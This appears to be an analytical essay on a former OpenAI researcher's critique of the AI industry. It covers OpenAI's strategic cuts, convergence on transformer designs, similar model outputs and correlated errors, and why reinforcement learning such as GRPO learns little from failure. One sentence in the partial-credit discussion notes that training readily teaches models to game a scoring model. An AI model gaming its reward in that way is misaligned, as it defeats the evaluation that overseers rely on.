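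This is a better argument against slow, fundamental research than quarterly user growth. If an automated researcher is two years away, a four-year project that starts today will probably spend its last two years on work a machine could have done faster. The weak point is the assumption that today's methods are enough to build the automated researcher. If building it requires an idea that only the four-year project would find, waiting for the automated researcher makes no sense. Chen was fairly relaxed about this. He doubted that continual learning was a single breakthrough that had to come first, and said there were many possible ways to get there.

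Chen and Pachocki had already called the automated researcher the main target of their research in September 2025, so OpenAI did not come up with it to answer its critics. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview by the venture capital firm a16z, they said they wanted to automate their own work first, and progress in other sciences too. They planned to measure progress by how long a model could reason and make headway on its own, which they then put at about one to five hours. The goal is long-term by any ordinary standard, but it is also a goal for language models, so pursuing it is consistent with both Chen's reply and the employees' complaint.

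The clearest cut was Sora, which OpenAI cancelled. President and co-founder Greg Brockman explained the decision in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called focus part of the theme of 2026. He said the technology was moving so fast, and computing power was so scarce, that the company had to "really prune" and keep the areas that help one another. He called Sora amazing technology but said entertainment was not a priority. This largely confirms what the Sora team had told the newspaper months before.

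The end of Sora was less clearly a loss for long-term research. Brockman talked about it as a consumer product, and a company that drops a video app to free up chips might well use them for science. OpenAI also kept working on images, despite the neglect that the DALL-E team described. The notes to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an interview with Altman and Brockman that covered the end of Sora, mention a coming model that "makes ridiculously great images".

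The Stratechery interviewer asked Brockman whether a model needs to learn continuously or whether it is enough to let it write things down. Brockman said that whether memory has to be in the weights, and whether the system is a transformer or something else, are "details". He cares more that the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he was impressed by how far models had got with written notes. These details are roughly the two research directions that Tworek named when he left. OpenAI could still fund them, but if its president sees them as details, it has little reason to put them ahead of a method that is already improving.

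Meanwhile, the main programme kept producing results. Brockman said Astra, the model OpenAI was launching, was its first to train on more than 100,000 GPUs. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

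The manuscripts contain hundreds of pieces of new mathematics. They are good evidence that OpenAI was still pursuing a long-term scientific goal, not just working on its chatbot, and that its main bet was reasonable. They can't show what the projects it turned down would have achieved.

### Did OpenAI lose its lead through its own mistakes?

Tworek also thought OpenAI was partly responsible for the pressure it was under. According to The Decoder, he told Core Memory that Google had caught up because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly with its head start. He gave Google some credit for making many of the right decisions. He was vague about OpenAI's mistakes, so the claim is difficult to test.

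There is little doubt that OpenAI lost its clear lead in model quality. Gemini 3 did better on independent benchmarks at the end of 2025, and a former employee told the Financial Times that Google and Anthropic had "consensus stronger models". OpenAI still had about 800 million users, far more than most competitors could hope for. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that its user base was now the advantage that mattered, because people's habits are harder to copy than a model.

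Two admissions from OpenAI's leaders support Tworek. Brockman told Stratechery that there was "some truth" in the idea that the company had been late to agents, which are models that carry out tasks using a computer. Chen said in December 2025 that OpenAI had spent the previous six months "supercharging" its pretraining and building a very strong team for it. Companies don't usually need to rebuild something they have looked after well, so neglecting pretraining may have been one of the mistakes.

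Google could have caught up without much help, though. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are the equivalent of 1.58 million H100 chips for Google DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI, but the uncertainty is wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more. With comparable computing power and a parent company that owns an enormous number of chips, Google DeepMind was always likely to get close. Calling the result "OpenAI's failure" is too strong when it has at least two good explanations.

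If weak pretraining was the problem, it also complicates Tworek's larger argument. Pretraining is the most conventional part of AI development, so neglecting it would mean that OpenAI had fallen behind on the standard method that labs share. The natural remedy would be to put more people and chips into that method, leaving fewer for new architectures.

The evidence better supports his praise of Anthropic. Tworek said the company had shown focus and strong execution with less computing power and a smaller team, and he called its work on coding models and agents remarkable. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's computing power is 1.19 million H100 equivalents, about 68% of its median for OpenAI, and Epoch considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in 2025. The Financial Times described Claude's progress in coding as one of the reasons for the code red.

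But focus also made life hard for researchers outside OpenAI's main programme. OpenAI became more like the company Tworek admired when it cancelled Sora and pursued fewer projects. He could consistently want a laboratory to sell one or two products and still explore many kinds of research, and his objection may have been that OpenAI sold many products while exploring few kinds of research. Anthropic's success with coding agents is evidence for having few products, but it doesn't particularly support the idea that a leading company should spend more on alternatives to the transformer.

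## Are the leading AI companies all building the same thing?

Anthropic competed with OpenAI by doing similar work with more focus. Tworek criticizes all the leading AI companies for doing similar work. According to The Decoder, he told Core Memory that they refine the same transformer technology and that their products barely differ. He said most users can't tell the best models apart, and that anyone who wants to work outside the mainstream of machine learning will struggle to find a place.

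Tworek objects to treating the transformer as the only path. By his account, the industry committed to it about six years earlier and has scaled it up ever since. He says this has worked and that there are still improvements to make.

Researchers often call this convergence homogenization, but the word covers several kinds of similarity that can occur separately. Two companies can train the same kind of network and get models that behave quite differently, or get the same answers from different networks, and customers may not notice in either case.

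### Why companies might converge

Tworek attributes homogenization to the same causes he gave for OpenAI's caution: the race for the best model, the need to justify spending on GPUs, fixed team boundaries and very high pay. These causes explain homogenization only if they lead companies to be cautious in the same way.

Competition pushes the leading AI companies most directly toward building similar models. They compare their models on the same public benchmarks, so a change that raises one company's score will probably raise the others' scores too. A model with an unusual strength that no benchmark measures gets little credit for it.

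Spending on GPUs also favours particular designs. During training, a transformer can process every piece of a text at once, which suits GPUs because they do many calculations in parallel. A network that had to read the text one piece at a time would leave much of that hardware idle, even if it learned more from each piece. Team structure could also favour particular designs if most companies divide their teams in the same way.

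Pay is the least convincing cause. Researchers with huge salaries have more to lose, but they also have savings to live on if they leave, and Tworek himself left. The Decoder adds that OpenAI reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, which in theory makes it safer to pursue an unpopular idea.

Copying probably matters at least as much as any of these. Four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with a description of the method. Private data also offers less protection than it used to, according to the summary of Bob McGrew's interview with Sequoia Capital, because AI can now redo much of the human work that went into creating it. When copying is easy, good ideas spread quickly, but companies gain less from finding them.

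### A sure gain or a long shot

AI laboratories choose between exploitation, which means using the best method they already know, and exploration, which means trying something uncertain that might turn out better. Suppose each of five laboratories can spend the next year either refining its current method for a sure gain of 3 or working on a risky project with a 10% chance of a gain of 20. The risky project has an expected gain of 2, so a laboratory that considers only its own results will refine its current method.

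But if the project succeeds, the four rivals can copy it and gain 20 each. The industry's expected gain is therefore

$$0.10 \times 5 \times 20 = 10$$

One laboratory would have to give up 3 to produce an expected 10 for everyone, and most of that 10 would go to its competitors. In general, suppose a project has probability $p$ of producing a gain $V$, $k$ rivals can copy it, and the laboratory has a sure alternative worth $g$. The project is worthwhile for the laboratory when $pV > g$ and for the industry when $p(k+1)V > g$. In this example, it is worthwhile for the industry above a 3% chance of success, but for the laboratory only above 15%. No laboratory will take on a project whose chance of success falls between those two figures, even if every research director is competent and brave.

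The argument depends heavily on a new architecture's chance of success. If that chance were 1%, the expected gain for all five laboratories together would be 1, and they would be right to keep refining. Tworek and Pachocki seem to have disagreed about this kind of estimate.

Being first can also be worth a lot. If a few months' lead raised the successful laboratory's own gain from 20 to 35, its expected gain would be 3.5 and it would explore out of self-interest alone. OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models may have been such a case. A new company has no leading product to refine, so it gives up very little by exploring. This is one reason to expect unusual research from companies like Core Automation.

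### The methods

The leading companies' methods are hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their best models. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, is one too. Chinese companies publish much more, and their models show which parts of the transformer are changing.

A standard transformer layer has two main parts. Attention collects information from earlier pieces of the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each piece separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called "experts", and a small router selects a few of them for each piece. The model can then store a great deal in its weights while using only a fraction of them at a time.

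| Model and company | Released | Total weights | Weights used per piece of text | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Full, with compressed memory |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Same type as DeepSeek-V3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Full in half the layers, nearby text only in the rest |
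| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | October 2025 | 48 billion | 3 billion | Linear in three layers out of four |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Selects relevant earlier pieces, a DeepSeek method |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Linear in three layers out of four |

All six are mixture-of-experts models that use about 3% to 6% of their weights at a time. Some also copy DeepSeek's designs. Kimi K2 closely follows DeepSeek-V3, with 384 experts per layer instead of 256, and GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek had published a few months earlier.

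Linear attention is the larger change. With full attention, the model compares each piece of text with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 pieces needs about 5 billion comparisons and a text twice as long needs about 20 billion. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. In its simplest form, the network turns piece number $t$ into a key $k_t$, which works like a label, a value $v_t$, which holds the information, and a query $q_t$, which describes what the piece needs from the others. It then updates the summary $S$ and reads from it:

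$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Each new piece of text takes the same amount of computation to process, however long the text is. But a summary of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long document, so Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 keep full attention in every fourth layer. Only those layers store detailed records of the earlier text, which is why Moonshot could report a memory saving of up to 75%.

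The Chinese company MiniMax tested this approach at considerable scale before returning to the standard design. Its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven out of every eight layers. For M2, nine months later, the company went back to full attention in every layer, explaining that the hybrid had done worse at complex, multi-step reasoning once the models got larger.

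Diffusion language models start with a blank or scrambled passage and fill in or correct many positions together over several rounds, instead of adding one piece of text at a time. Google demonstrated an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion weights and reported results close to those of a Llama 3 model of the same size. Their model still used a transformer.

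Tworek is mostly right about methods. The published designs contain a lot of good engineering, but nearly all of it makes a transformer cheaper to run or able to handle longer texts. The weights of all six models in the table stay fixed after release, which is what Tworek most wants to change.

### Do the models give the same answers?

The best-known study of similar outputs is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had each of 25 models answer every question 50 times. A separate model turned each answer into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the answers have little in common.

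Repeated answers from a single model were very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. More surprisingly, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The figure was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries. Their descriptions of a phone case shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising".

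These figures are less dramatic than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that the original study's only comparison was with answers to different questions, which have almost nothing in common. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Some of the effect remained, since ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference figure is not a matched baseline.

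Neither group had a set of human answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided both problems by asking for a single word. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and counted identical answers. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When they could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

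Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, using an older survey of American students. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is imperfect, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and a more varied group of people would probably have spread their answers further. But the survey's limitations are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

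Reasoning, Tworek's own invention, seems to contribute to the similarity between models. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, comparing their answers with and without it, and 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned. This makes sense if a model that reasons about a vague question tries to work out the expected answer.

It is less clear that models are becoming more alike over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and concluded that they were getting less creative in open-ended tasks. Parikh found no general trend once he separated small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional with successive releases, while several newer Claude models became less so.

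In some fields, similar wording also makes people's thinking look more alike than it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studies code that people submitted to data science contests between 2019 and 2026, and argues that AI makes the code look more alike without necessarily making the approaches more alike.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

A stricter test of similarity is whether models make the same mistakes, since agreement on right answers is harmless. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged across pairs, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among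 the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, 87%, for models that failed the same legal question. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Taking the majority answer from several chatbots can therefore be less accurate than asking one good one.

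Random choice is a low bar for comparison, though, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and human students fall for the same ones. Both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used also draw on a question set called MMLU, and Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When the answer key is wrong, two good models can both give the correct answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. This happens more as models improve, because they make fewer real mistakes. It may partly explain Kim and colleagues' most striking result, that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors agree.

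Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none ($0.75^{20}$). Some of the gap is agreement about who is qualified, since a weak applicant should do badly with every employer. The rest would be harmful, because a person whom one model underrates can't recover by applying elsewhere.

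### Would a different architecture make models less alike?

Tworek proposes a new architecture to remedy the sameness, but the current architecture may not be why the answers are similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments, lists the shared use of transformers as one of several likely causes, along with the shared goal of predicting the next piece of text and similar training afterwards.

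Experiments that separate the stages of training suggest that models give similar answers mainly because of what they learn in pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a pretrained Llama model to follow instructions, using data that included some examples of metaphors. They added one deliberately odd metaphor for each of five topics, such as "time is a sandwich". When they then asked for a metaphor about time, in the same words as the training example, the model still compared time to a river most often, in 48% of its answers. It picked up the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times. A single added example was enough to make a metaphor more common if the model already tended to use it.

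Parikh found something similar in models whose developers publish every stage of training. In OLMo, an open model with 32 billion weights, early training on example conversations had by far the largest effect on how often the model gave the usual answer, raising the share from 23% to 54%. But even before this training, the model ranked that answer first among the likely candidates in 68% of categories. The training made it more likely to give an answer it already ranked highly.

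In the regression by Kim and colleagues, architecture played a modest role. On the larger leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors about 8 percentage points more often, and two models from the same company about 7 points more often. Accurate models made similar errors even when they had different makers and architectures. The architectures were mostly variations on the transformer, so the study can't show how a completely different design would behave.

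DeepSeek's models show how much a model's answers can change while its design stays nearly the same. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among those of all the others, in bits, where each extra bit means half as likely. One version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.61. V3.2, which DeepSeek developed from the same base with further training, scored 3.23, the third highest of the 105.

So a new architecture that learned from the same internet text might well call time a river too. Tworek could accept this and keep his main argument, because he wants new designs for the abilities they might learn. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence for his case, even though they seem to illustrate it.

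### Can users tell the products apart?

The best public data on this comes from websites where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used the largest of them, Chatbot Arena. In a year, the gap between the scores of the first and tenth models had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4%, and only 0.7% separated the top two. The leaders scored just under 1,400, so these gaps come to about 75 points and 10 points. On the site's scale, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

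$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the votes, and a lead of 75 means 60.6%. A user who tried both of the top models a few times could not reliably tell which one the public preferred. The figures date from early 2025, and the companies have changed places since, but the figures agree well with what Tworek said a year later.

But a vote close to 50% can hide real differences. If half of users prefer short answers and half long ones, a terse model and a wordy one will tie, even though everyone can tell them apart. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. Preference votes alone can't settle Tworek's claim. The right experiment would be to ask people to identify the model, as in a blind tasting where two of the three glasses hold the same wine.

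Differences between models also depend on the task, as OpenAI's blind comparisons of o1-preview with GPT-4o showed. Tworek praised Anthropic's coding models in the same interview as his remark about users. Both can be true if most users don't write software, but programmers account for a large part of the industry's revenue. OpenAI's "code red" over Gemini 3 suggests that its managers didn't consider the leading products interchangeable.

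### Is there anywhere else to go?

Tworek's claim about jobs was probably too gloomy even in January 2026. Google, one of the large companies he was criticising, employs Ali Behrouz, who appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning* to discuss his research on new architectures that could learn continually. His research is close to what Tworek wanted to do.

Steve Jang, managing partner of the investment firm Kindred Ventures, told Fortune (2026) that he expected "many different types of models with many different philosophies and architectures". His firm was backing several companies that build world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton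 and Khurram Javed*.

But Sutton is among the most famous people in the field, and Tworek had led the work on o1. Tworek's complaint fits a researcher with an equally strange idea and no reputation much better than it fits him, because that researcher can't easily raise money for a laboratory and would still need a patient employer with many GPUs.

### Perhaps the recipe is right

The leading AI companies may all use transformers because transformers work best, not because the companies lack courage. Passenger jets from rival manufacturers look almost identical because their engineers face the same physics and have found roughly the same solution. McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, holds a strong version of this view. According to the title of his Sequoia Capital interview, the breakthroughs needed for AGI have already been made.

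The companies' agreement would be strong evidence for their shared method if each had tested the alternatives and rejected them, but it adds little to the first company's result if the others copied that company's method. The industry has done some of both. MiniMax built a large hybrid model and found a weakness in it, while Moonshot started from a design that DeepSeek had already shown to work.

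Even a fair test can favour transformers, because thousands of researchers have spent years improving them, the software that trains them and the chips that run them. A new architecture may lose its first comparison because nobody has had time to find its best settings, and a cautious company will then stop funding it. Alibaba used linear attention in Qwen3.5 after MiniMax had given it up, which suggests that one negative result isn't enough reason to abandon a design.

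The comparison with aircraft also assumes that everyone agrees on what the machine is for. Airlines want to carry passengers cheaply and safely, and they can measure both. AI companies mostly measure how well a finished model handles a task it sees for the first time, and transformers do well by that standard. A model that did slightly worse at first but learned from its mistakes over time would score lower on nearly every benchmark the companies use.

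## Why do current models struggle to learn from failure?

A week after his Core Memory interview came out, Tworek told the podcast Unsupervised Learning that no current model learns well from its mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he said that when models fail, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly", because they lack a good way to change their beliefs and internal knowledge in response. He wouldn't call a model AGI if it can't "get unstuck" on a hard problem.

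The complaint that models struggle to learn from failure covers three abilities, and models are not equally bad at them. Suppose a model is repairing a program and its first repair breaks something else. Recovering means working out what went wrong and trying another repair. Retaining the lesson means avoiding the same mistake in a different program next month. Learning efficiently means needing only one such mistake rather than a thousand. People do all three at once, but in a language model they depend on different mechanisms.

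### Where the lesson goes

Because a released model's weights stay fixed, the model can retain a lesson only if software saves it as a note and includes that note in a later context.

Notes work well for facts, such as why a certain test keeps failing, but less well for skills, just as written advice about balance doesn't teach anyone to ride a bicycle. The software also has to retrieve the right note at the right moment, and a model that explains its failure incorrectly will save that explanation and then rely on it. Researchers can also change the weights after release.

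Models have become very good at learning from a few examples in their context. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this directly, and o1 had only modest scores on them in 2024. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the harder second version in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules by trying things. On that version it scored 30.2%, the highest result at the time. The difference suggests that models learn quickly from examples someone has chosen for them, and less well from their own failed attempts.

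Changing the weights takes many more examples. Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the metaphor "time is a sandwich" five to seven times when they tried to teach it to a model. Reinforcement learning needs far more repetition. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training system from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University that takes 512 problems at a time and has the model attempt each one 16 times, for a total of 8,192 attempts in a single round of training.

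### One success in sixteen attempts

The method behind most open reasoning models is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It works like the training on the counting problem, except that it also divides each attempt's difference from the average score by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how widely the scores vary:

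$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage of attempt $i$. It determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt's text.

Suppose one of 16 attempts at a hard problem succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.0625 \times 0.9375} \approx 0.242$$

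The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about +3.87. Each failure gets −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26. In the counting example, where success was more common, a correct attempt would have got only +1.29. The division therefore sensibly gives a success more weight in training when it is rare.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if the attempts ruled out several tempting approaches. (The standard deviation is also zero, so *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

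This happens often on hard problems. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, all 16 fail with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also works out how many attempts it takes, on average, to get at least one success and one failure, so that there is something to compare:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

| Chance of success per attempt | All 16 fail | All 64 fail | Average attempts needed for a comparison |
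|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | 3 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 1,000 |

Shao and colleagues used 64 attempts per problem, which helps a lot at a 10% success rate and very little at 0.1%.

Even when a group includes both successes and failures, the scores reveal little about why an attempt failed. A score of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, and at a 1% success rate it carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is the expected result. Yu and colleagues allowed each attempt to run to 20,480 tokens, and basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A program's error message usually explains more about what went wrong, but GRPO can't use it unless the model reads it during the attempt.

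GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. With the usual limit of 20%, a piece of text with a 1% probability can rise to only about 1.2%, so it needs at least 22 updates to reach 50%. A piece with a 90% probability can become almost certain in one update. Yu and colleagues found that the model's attempts at some problems soon became nearly identical. Identical attempts all succeed or all fail, which leaves GRPO no difference in results to learn from. The researchers raised the upper limit to 28%, which kept the attempts more varied.

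### Can better training get more out of failure?

The simplest remedy is to discard any group in which all the attempts failed or all succeeded, and to keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. The discarded groups have no effect on the weights, but if they stay in the batch they take up places, so each update depends on fewer problems and is noisier. When Yu and colleagues added this step, their model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of their changes. *DSPO* (2025) uses the same filter to train models that search for information.

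Discarding doesn't always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) used eight attempts per problem and found that accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the models did better without discarding. The extra sampling also used considerably more computing power, but Yu and colleagues had found that it hardly affected their total training time because the model needed fewer updates.

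Discarding a hard problem doesn't teach the model to solve it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering out the hardest and easiest problems concentrates training on those of medium difficulty, although a model has most to learn from the hardest. It proposes giving hard problems more attempts. This is practical at a 1% success rate, but at 0.1% the model needs about a thousand attempts to learn anything, and more attempts don't help if it has no chance of success.

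*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies a less obvious problem with discarding. A correct attempt at a hard problem nearly always has failures beside it, so the filter rarely removes it. But at a 1% success rate, a failed attempt has a success among the other 15 attempts in its group only 14% of the time. The filter removes the remaining 86% of failed attempts, which had an advantage of zero. This makes the average push against a failed attempt about seven times as strong, while the average push towards a correct one barely changes. The paper concludes that the model mainly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has already given. This is an inefficient way to learn from failure, because a hard problem has many other wrong answers. Within any single group the pushes still add up to zero, so the theorem alone doesn't show how much harm this does in practice.

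Other remedies make success more likely. Developers can start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves. If practice on related problems raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that all 16 attempts fail drops from 98% to 44%. Developers can also give the model the first part of a known solution as a hint, let it finish, and shorten the hint as it gets better. A hint for the counting problem might be that 66 of the numbers are multiples of both 3 and 5.

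Partial credit lets a model learn from its failed attempts. Shao and colleagues tested a version in which a second model scores every step of the working, and training then rewards or penalises each piece of text according to the scores of the steps that follow. A proof that goes wrong only in its last line can still be rewarded for the earlier steps. But the second model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning readily trains the first model to write text that scores higher than it should. For this reason, Yu and colleagues scored only the final answer.

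These remedies work best on problems people already understand. Giving a hint requires a known solution, giving partial credit requires a reliable way to judge unfinished work, and choosing easier problems to train on first requires some idea of which ones lead to the hard one. Researchers working on an original problem may have none of these.

### New abilities or better odds?

If training can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed, it may never give a model a new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used the Codex paper's pass@$k$ measure, which is the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original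 models did better with many.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With a single attempt, its average score rises from 2% to 45%, which makes it much more useful. With 256 attempts, the original model solves each problem 99% of the time, while the trained model can solve only one and scores 50%.

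Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the original models and could not go beyond them. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger model, could add new patterns of reasoning.

A finding by Yu and colleagues seems to contradict this. Early in training, their model almost never checked or corrected its earlier steps, but later it did so regularly. They described checking and correcting as entirely new modes of reasoning. But a habit that appears once in ten thousand attempts can look new when it becomes common. The two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning takes behaviour that was too rare to be useful and makes it dependable.

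Measuring ability by many attempts can also count lucky guesses as successes. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one. Some of the original models' successes in mathematics after many attempts may be lucky guesses with bad reasoning. Luck is a poor explanation for success in programming, where the program has to pass its tests.

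Two replies suggest that the limit depends on the problems and on the training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, letting both generate the same total amount of text. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, but the reasoning models did better on newer problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty. The ordinary models had already been through other training, so this is not quite the comparison that Yue and colleagues made. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can go beyond their original abilities when training introduces problems in a suitable order. That fits the arithmetic of GRPO, since training on easier problems can help a model occasionally solve one it had always failed.

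Yue and colleagues' conclusion is probably too strong as a general law, but it describes a real weakness. Raising a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to 90% gives it a new ability in practice. The difficulty is finding the first success, and the failures before it help very little.

### Apple's puzzles

The Apple study became famous for a different result, about recovery within a single task. Shojaee and colleagues used four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and a simulator that checked every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat,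 and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested reasoning models including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and on Tower of Hanoi the decline began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size where the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although they were well under their output limit.

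To see how this happened, Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 considered while it was thinking. On medium puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions before reaching the right one. On the hardest ones, it often stuck with an early wrong solution and never found a correct one. Models in 2025 could therefore recover from failure, but not reliably on the hardest puzzles.

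A model can't recover from a mistake it doesn't detect. In one attempt at River Crossing with just two actors and two agents, Claude 3.7 checked repeatedly for errors, but the checks were unreliable. It rejected three legal openings as rule violations, then returned to one of them and completed a plan. It called the result "Perfect!" even though the plan broke the rules by leaving an actor with the wrong agent.

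Small uncorrected errors might also explain much of the collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A model that made each move correctly 99.33% of the time and never noticed or corrected a mistake would do about as well, since $0.9933^{255} \approx 0.18$. It would solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk ones. Its accuracy on each move would be the same for all three sizes, but on a graph the drop would look like a sudden loss of reasoning.

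Slips at a constant rate can't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Giving models the full method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. They solved the five-disk version almost perfectly but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few in training.

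### Was the test fair?

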